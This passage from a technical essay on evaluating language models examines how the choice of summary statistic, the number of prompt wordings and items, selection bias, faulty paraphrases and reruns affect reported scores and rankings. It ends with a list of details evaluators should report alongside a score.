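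The formats differ in small ways, such as whether the options have letters or numbers. In the two formats that differ only in this way, Gemma won with letters and Qwen3 14B won with numbers, whatever the order of the options. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from replies that the marking program couldn't read, so Gemma may have lost points just for replying with a letter when the options had numbers. A developer who controls the format can avoid this problem and should choose Gemma. Someone who has to accept other people's formats has a good reason to prefer Qwen3 14B.

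### The condition for a reversal

Simple arithmetic shows when the template-level statistics will disagree. Suppose model X leads model Y on the mean by *g* points. Let *u* be the distance from a model's mean up to its maximum, and *d* the distance from its mean down to its minimum. Then

$$Y \text{ leads on the maximum if } u_Y - u_X > g \qquad Y \text{ leads on the minimum if } d_X - d_Y > g$$

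The ranking therefore reverses only when two models have close means and their scores spread out differently. If Model B leads Model A by 7 points on the mean, but A's maximum is 25 points above its mean and B's is only 3 above, the 22-point difference exceeds B's lead and A has the higher maximum. This happened in the NVIDIA results on AGIEval. Llama 3 70B's mean was 1 point higher than Mistral Large's, but Mistral's maximum was 6 points above its own mean and Llama's was only 2.2 above, so Mistral had the higher maximum.

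If two models have the same *u* and *d*, their order can't change. It also can't change when one model leads under every prompt, as Llama 3 70B Instruct did on MMLU as a whole. A wording that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking either.

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) points out that much of the difference between models on the item-level worst follows from their average accuracy. If a model answers each of *k* wordings correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets an item right under all of them with probability $p^k$. This rises with *p*, so the mean and the item-level worst rank such models identically, though the gaps between high-scoring models are wider on the item-level worst than on the mean.

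Their results on reworded mathematical theorems are fairly close to the formula's predictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time and DeepSeek V3 96.4%. With six wordings, the formula predicts that they would get about 40% and 80% of theorems right under every wording, and the actual figures were 50% and 82%. Most of the 32-point gap on the worst case therefore comes from the 10-point gap on the mean. The actual figures tend to be higher than predicted because mistakes cluster on certain theorems. Two models with similar means can swap ranks on the item-level worst case if one model's mistakes cluster more.

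Worst-case scores still add information beyond average accuracy. Every model got the same 43 theorems right in the standard wording, but Haiku failed at least one rewording for 41.9% of them, compared with 4.7% for DeepSeek.

Changing the set of prompts can reverse a ranking even when the statistic stays the same. When Thomas and Thomas turned comparisons around, for example by writing "0 ≤ x" for "x ≥ 0", GPT-4o made no mistakes and Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time. When they spelled out definitions, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Claude 6–8%. Faulty variants can also change a ranking. Thomas and Thomas found 4 wrong paraphrases in 129 groups in the MathCheck benchmark, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to last among four models. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing invalid paraphrases hardly changed their rankings, even when they ranked models by maximum score,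 but they had far more prompts per task.

### Recent models

Few studies of leading models publish enough scores to compare the statistics, but *AlienBench* (2026) does. It asks models to describe a creature from another planet. Three language models then judge how many of ten features, such as body plan and means of movement, differ from those of typical life on Earth, giving a score from 0 to 10. To check the effect of wording, *AlienBench* tested ten models on the original request and five rewordings. The table below shows the mean, highest and lowest of each model's six scores.

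| | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 7.13 | 8.83 | 6.50 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6.62 | 7.97 | 5.16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.87 | 7.80 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.16 | 7.63 | 3.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.10 | 6.77 | 3.77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.51 | 6.57 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.28 | 5.40 | 3.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.11 | 6.83 | 2.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.53 | 5.07 | 2.13 |
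| GPT-6 Luna | 2.44 | 3.43 | 1.80 |

The top three and bottom two models rank the same on every statistic, and only the five in between change order. Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth on the mean, seventh on the highest score and fourth on the lowest, while DeepSeek is eighth on the mean and the lowest score but fifth on the highest. Some of these changes are certainly noise, because each rewording had only ten responses per model. For example, Claude leads Llama by 0.03 points on the lowest score.

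In this test, changing the statistic also alters the ranking less than switching from one prompt wording to another. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, is between 0.85 and 0.95 for the three pairs of statistics, compared with a median of 0.75 for pairs of individual wordings. Some of the agreement between statistics is automatic because all three use the same six scores. The test measures unusualness, with no right or wrong answers, and a 14-billion-parameter model ranks first, so the results are weak evidence about rankings on mathematics or programming.

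Other recent studies compare prompts rather than statistics, but in most of them the rankings were also stable at the top and bottom. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tested 15 models with three prompts. A model's overall score typically varied by 0.034 across the prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Some models still moved by up to seven places because scores in the middle of the table were close. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the prompt given to the model that marks the answers. Across 12 versions, the safest and least safe of six models kept their places, and reversals occurred only among the four in the middle.

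Rewording the prompt can change which model ranks first. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), it moved GPT-4o between first and third place among four models on a question-answering task, and Qwen3.6-Plus between first and fourth.

*Humanity's First Exam*, described earlier, provides the strongest evidence from current models on tasks with correct answers. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in the same order whether they were scored on one try or had to get all 16 tries right. But rewording explains only part of the inconsistency in that test.

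A decisive study would test several leading models on the same large set of checked prompts, using tasks people use the models for, and publish each model's full score table. It would rank the models by maximum, mean, a low percentile and item-level worst, taking the maximum from held-out items. To estimate how many reversals occur by chance, the researchers could split the items into two halves, compute the same statistic on each, and count the pairs of models that change places. If switching from the mean to the worst case reversed 8% of pairs and switching halves reversed 7%, the choice of statistic would hardly matter for ranking those models. If the figures were 25% and 7%, a leaderboard would need to report more than one statistic.

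## How the number of prompts and test items moves each statistic

Two evaluators who report the same statistic for the same model and task should get about the same number. Otherwise their results aren't comparable, even if the statistic suits its purpose. Testing more prompts makes the mean and percentiles more precise, but it also tends to raise the maximum and lower the minimum, even though the model hasn't changed.

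### Adding prompts

Cao and colleagues measured how the worst and best scores of Llama 2 70B change with the number of prompt wordings. They took every combination of 1 to 11 wordings of each request, found the worst and best scores in each combination, and averaged the results.

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 29.2% | 21.0% | 15.4% | 11.2% | 9.4% |
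| Best | 29.2% | 37.3% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 54.9% |

The average is 29.2% however many wordings the evaluator uses. In the table, each doubling of the number of wordings raised the best score by 7 to 8 points, though each extra wording mattered less than the one before. Cao and colleagues conclude that the extremes level off and that ten paraphrases are enough, but 22 wordings would probably have widened the gap between the best and worst scores by several more points.

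Template-level statistics behave in the same way. Suppose a model's accuracy varies across prompts along a bell curve, with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator has enough items to measure each prompt exactly. The expected results are:

| Prompts tested | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 77.7% | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| Mean | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5th percentile | 62.3% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
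| Minimum | 62.3% | 57.5% | 53.8% |

With 10 prompts, the 5th percentile is the minimum. With 100, it is typically within about a point of its final value, and the mean is within about half a point. The maximum and minimum keep moving apart as the number of prompts grows.

Estimating percentiles near the middle also takes fewer model answers than estimating extreme ones. In tests of PromptEval, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the median accurately from 200 answers, about 1% of the score table, but usually needed more for extreme percentiles.

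### One hundred equally good prompts

Too few test items can create differences between prompts that don't exist. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% under each of 100 prompts, and the evaluator tests each prompt on its own random set of 100 items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 100 values from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre. The evaluator should therefore expect a maximum near 81.5% and a minimum near 58.5%, a spread of 23 points even though wording has no real effect.

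The next table shows how far the expected maximum exceeds the true 70% in tests of other sizes. The expected minimum is below 70% by about the same amount.

| | 100 items per prompt | 1,000 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 prompts | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 prompts | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |

The mean in the original example is computed from 10,000 answers, so its standard error is only about half a point. Percentiles are less accurate here. As the evaluator adds prompts, the estimated 5th percentile converges to about 62.5%, although the true value is 70%, and only adding more items per prompt can correct this error.

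Real tests are sometimes this small. Maia Polo and colleagues note that the LMentry tasks in Mizrahi and colleagues' data had between 26 and 100 items. Flan-T5-XL's scores of 19% with "excludes" and 81% with "lacks" match 5 and 21 correct answers out of 26. A difference of 16 answers is hard to explain by chance, but on 26 items a prompt that is no better than another could easily score 9 percentage points higher by chance.

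Testing every prompt on the same items reduces the problem. An unusually easy set of items then raises all the scores together, and prompts differ only on items where the wording changes the result. Suppose the model always gets 60 of the 100 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right under each prompt. The mean is still 70%, but the standard deviation between prompts falls to 2.2 points. The expected maximum and minimum are about 75.6% and 64.4%, so the spread is about half what it was. The highest-scoring prompt was still lucky on those 20 items and will probably not be as lucky on others.

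### New items for the maximum and the minimum

Scoring the winner on held-out items removes this luck. In the example of 100 equal prompts, the winner would average 70% on new items, its true accuracy.

When prompts really do differ, a held-out score has a limitation of its own. Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points around 70%, and each prompt again has its own 100 items. If both the true differences and the noise follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

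$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \text{SE}^2} = \frac{3^2}{3^2 + 4.6^2} \approx 0.30$$

The expected scores are then roughly as follows.

| | Score on the items used to choose it | True extreme among the 100 prompts | Score on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 83.7% | 77.5% | 74.1% |
| Worst prompt | 56.3% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

The held-out score of 74.1% is a fair estimate for the prompt the evaluator chose, so it is the right figure for a developer who will deploy that prompt. It is lower than the true maximum because a noisy search usually misses the best prompt. On average, the true maximum lies between the two measured scores, and an evaluator can report both.

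Experiments support this arithmetic. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied small models that rewrite their own prompts and keep the best version. It compared scores on the 8 to 256 items used to choose the winning prompt with scores on 600 other items. Across nine settings, the share of the winner's lead that remained on the other items was close to the share predicted from the noise in the scores.

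Marchenko and Somov checked whether a prompt optimiser had overlooked a better prompt among the 5 to 17 candidates it tried in each run. On the test data, the best candidate seemed to beat the chosen one by 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale. After a correction for selection, the difference was −0.001. The check covered one benchmark and one model.

Two rankings of prompts can be highly correlated and still have different best prompts. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* tested 20 hand-written prompts on five random subsets of each benchmark. For Phi-3 Mini on 200 GSM8K items, the rankings from two subsets had an average correlation of 0.91, but only 2 of the 10 pairs of subsets had the same best prompt. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each of the five 200-item subsets had a different best prompt. The paper recommends penalising prompts whose scores vary between subsets.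 In its own tests, this rule picked a better prompt than the plain average in 6 of 18 cases, a worse one in 4 and an equally good one in 8. Using more items would therefore probably help more than using a more complex selection rule.

Predicting the missing scores does not correct for selection either. Zhang and colleagues applied PromptEval to tuned prompts on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Its estimates were more than 8 points too low when it used 5% of the score table, and approached the winning prompt's inflated score when it used most of the table. SIREN, which scores prompts on held-out items, had errors under 0.1 points, but Zhang and colleagues measured all the errors against the quantity SIREN is designed to estimate.

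As with the maximum, evaluators need to find the worst prompt on one set of items and score it on another to estimate the minimum. They seldom do this. A developer who publishes an inflated maximum may face accusations of prompt hacking, while a minimum that is too low looks like caution. But it is just as wrong, and it can make a model seem more sensitive to prompt wording than it is.

Testing on new items doesn't correct an item-level worst score, because the evaluator picks the worst wording separately for each item. If the model's answers vary between runs, the evaluator can run each wording once on an item, pick the worst, then run that wording again and score only the second answer.

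The spread and the standard deviation are also too large when scores are noisy. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) deals with the same problem in comparisons of a model's performance between groups. Its correction for the variance carries over to prompts:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{Var}(S_i) - \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\text{SE}_i^2$$

If the result is negative, the evaluator reports zero. For the 100 equal prompts, the observed variance should be about 21 and the average squared standard error is also 21, so the formula correctly gives a wording effect close to zero. When all prompts share the same items, the evaluator should subtract only the noise that differs between prompts, because subtracting the full squared standard error would remove too much.

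### Item-level scores and the number of wordings

Item-level extremes depend even more on the number of prompts. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time, independently for each wording, the $p^k$ formula of Thomas and Thomas gives an item-level worst-case score of 77% for 5 wordings, 60% for 10 and 36% for 20. A reader might therefore think the same model unreliable from the 20-wording score but not from the 5-wording score.

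If the model instead always fails the same 5% of items, its item-level worst-case score is 95% no matter how many wordings are tested. Readers can't tell these cases apart without knowing the number of wordings.

In the BenchDrift results of Thakur and colleagues, the number of variants per problem ranges from 3 to 92. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each variant correctly, independently of the others, it would answer all 3 correctly 86% of the time and all 92 less than 1% of the time. The problems with the most variants therefore lower the worst-case score most. Comparisons between models are still fair because every model answered the same variants, but comparisons between benchmarks are less fair. GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its correct answers on GSM8K and 71% on MMLU, but MMLU problems had more variants on average, which may explain some of the difference.

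Thakur and colleagues also asked how many variants a test needs. With about 13 per problem, 67.2% of problems had at least one variant that changed the result. One random variant found 30% of those problems, five found 74% and ten found 93%. They infer that a smaller test would lose little. But these last three figures are shares of the problems found with the full set, so they can't show how many more a larger set would find.

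An evaluator can make such scores comparable by fixing *k*. If item *j* has $n_j$ wordings and the model answers $c_j$ of them correctly, the chance that *k* wordings drawn at random are all correct gives

$$\text{worst}@k = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\binom{c_j}{k}\Big/\binom{n_j}{k}$$

A problem with 19 correct answers out of 20 scores 0 in the ordinary item-level worst, but 0.85 when *k* is 3. BenchDrift's results would allow *k* = 3 without leaving out any problem. Kelly and colleagues took a simpler approach and made every family of questions the same size. They dropped 6 of their 321 starting questions because they couldn't write four suitable variants for them.

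### The expected best and worst after *k* tries

The best and worst scores across templates can be corrected in a similar way. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues developed the method in *Show Your Work* (2019) for people who train a model many times with different settings and publish the best result. They proposed reporting the expected maximum after *k* random tries, for every *k* up to the number actually made. In one comparison, a simple classifier was expected to beat a neural network when researchers tried fewer than 10 settings, but the neural network was expected to do better when they tried more.

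For prompts, sort the *I* scores from lowest to highest, so that $S_{(1)}$ is the minimum and $S_{(I)}$ the maximum. The chance that all *k* random draws fall among the lowest *j* scores is $(j/I)^k$, which leads to the formula of Dodge and colleagues:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\max\text{ of }k] = \sum_{j=1}^{I} S_{(j)}\left[\left(\frac{j}{I}\right)^k - \left(\frac{j-1}{I}\right)^k\right]$$

This formula allows the same prompt to be drawn twice. For that reason it tends to give too low a value, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. They average over all sets of *k* different results instead. The same reasoning in reverse gives the expected minimum:

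$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\max\text{ of }k] = \sum_{j=1}^{I}\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{I}{k}}S_{(j)} \qquad \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\min\text{ of }k] = \sum_{j=1}^{I}\frac{\binom{I-j}{k-1}}{\binom{I}{k}}S_{(j)}$$

Both equal the mean when *k* = 1, and they are the ordinary maximum and minimum when *k* = *I*. The table shows their values for the invented Models A and B.

| Prompts tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
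|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, expected best | 65.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| Model B, expected best | 72.0% | 73.6% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Model A, expected worst | 65.0% | 51.5% | 45.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| Model B, expected worst | 72.0% | 70.4% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 69.0% |

B is the better choice for a developer who will use the first prompt that comes to mind, but A is better for one who will test at least two prompts and keep the best. An evaluator with 20 prompts and another with 200 can also compare their results at the same *k*, such as *k* = 10, if their prompts come from similar sources.

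The repair assumes random tries, whereas a prompt optimiser learns from its earlier attempts. It also can't predict beyond the number of prompts tested, and it is unreliable close to that number. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 results, resampled 95% intervals contained the true expected maximum only about 70% of the time by *k* = 20. An evaluator who wants a figure for 20 tries should therefore test many more than 50 prompts, or treat the interval with suspicion.

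Fixing *k* doesn't remove selection bias either. For the 100 equal prompts, each with its own 100 items, the expected best score in ten tries is about 77%, although every prompt's true accuracy is 70%. Reporting the best case fairly requires both stating *k* and scoring the winning prompt on new items.

### Faulty paraphrases

Larger sets of prompts usually come from a language model, and some of the prompts it writes don't describe the same task. Mizrahi and colleagues tested how much this matters by ranking their models with and without the faulty paraphrases. The table gives the average agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau.

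| | Maximum | Mean | Combined performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry | 0.963 | 0.978 | 0.948 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.966 |

They left out one LMentry task, where they blame most of the disagreement on an error in the marking program. They suggest that evaluators may not need to check paraphrases by hand.

That is reasonable advice for ranking models on one of these three statistics. A faulty prompt seldom gets the highest score, and it lowers every model's mean by a similar amount. The advice is riskier for absolute scores. If 10% of prompts were faulty and scored zero, a mean of 70% would fall to 63%.

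Mizrahi and colleagues did not run this check for the minimum, where the result would probably have been much worse. Their totals imply about 24 faulty paraphrases per LMentry task and 27 per BIG-bench Hard task, and any one of these could set the minimum. Low percentiles would not have helped, because a percentile protects against faulty prompts only if the percentage of prompts that are faulty is smaller than that percentile. When 10% of the prompts are faulty and score lowest, the 5th percentile is also a faulty prompt's score.

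At the item level, repeating BenchDrift with other helper models changed the average gain from rewording by no more than 2.9 points, far less than the average loss.

### Rewording and rerunning

One answer per table cell isn't enough to distinguish the effect of a new wording from ordinary variation between runs. A model that is right 95% of the time under any wording would get only 36% of items right all 20 times if it were run 20 times with the original wording, so rewording isn't the cause of its low worst-case score.

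The simplest control is to run the original prompt as many times as there are variants and compute the same statistic on those runs. Only the difference between that result and the result across variants reflects the wording. Faghih and colleagues follow the same principle when they compare repeated answers with answers to reworded questions.

Some of this variation can remain even at temperature 0, the setting that Thakur and colleagues used. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed point out that differences in hardware and in how a server groups requests can change the output. Losses as large as BenchDrift's probably have other causes, but a gap of a few points could come from this variation alone.

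Reruns can also make the mean more precise. If each of *J* items gets *r* runs, Indeed's formula for the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{J}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1+(r-1)\rho}{r}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single results and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item. If ρ is 0, a rerun is worth as much as a new item, and if ρ is 1, it is worth nothing. At ρ = 0.5, five runs reduce the error by 23%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 29%. Indeed's estimates of ρ on MMLU-Pro ranged from about 0 to 0.9, so a small pilot is worthwhile before paying for reruns. The formula also holds when each item gets *r* random wordings of its own instead of *r* runs.

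To get a margin of error for the mean, Indeed recommends drawing items at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each item together, and recomputing the score many times. In a simulation with 200 items and five runs, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Intervals based on the most common of the five answers never contained it, because an interval is valid only for the statistic the evaluator computed, and a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single answer. With two possible answers, for example, a model that is right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time by a majority vote of three.

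### Details to report with a score

A pilot can also show how large the test should be. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) repeatedly drew samples of 4 to 128 questions from TruthfulQA and measured how much the estimated instability varied between draws. It recommends the smallest number of questions at which that variation levels off. An evaluator can choose the number of prompts the same way, using the statistic they plan to report.

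Readers then need the following details to interpret the score:

- how many prompts the evaluator tested, who or what wrote them, and how anyone checked them, preferably with the prompts themselves;
- how many items each prompt had, whether all prompts shared the same items, and the range if the number of wordings varied between items;
- whether the evaluator averaged over items before comparing prompts, or took the best or worst result for each item first;
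- how the evaluator found the best or worst prompt, including how many others were tried and whether the published score comes from new items;
- how many times the model answered each prompt, and at what temperature;
- a margin of error, with a note on whether it covers the choice of items, the choice of prompts, variation between runs, or all three.

All of this fits in two sentences, such as "We tested 100 machine-written, hand-checked templates on the same 300 items, and the one that did best scored 77% on 300 new items, with one answer per item at temperature 0. The 95% margin of error is 5 points and covers only the choice of new items."
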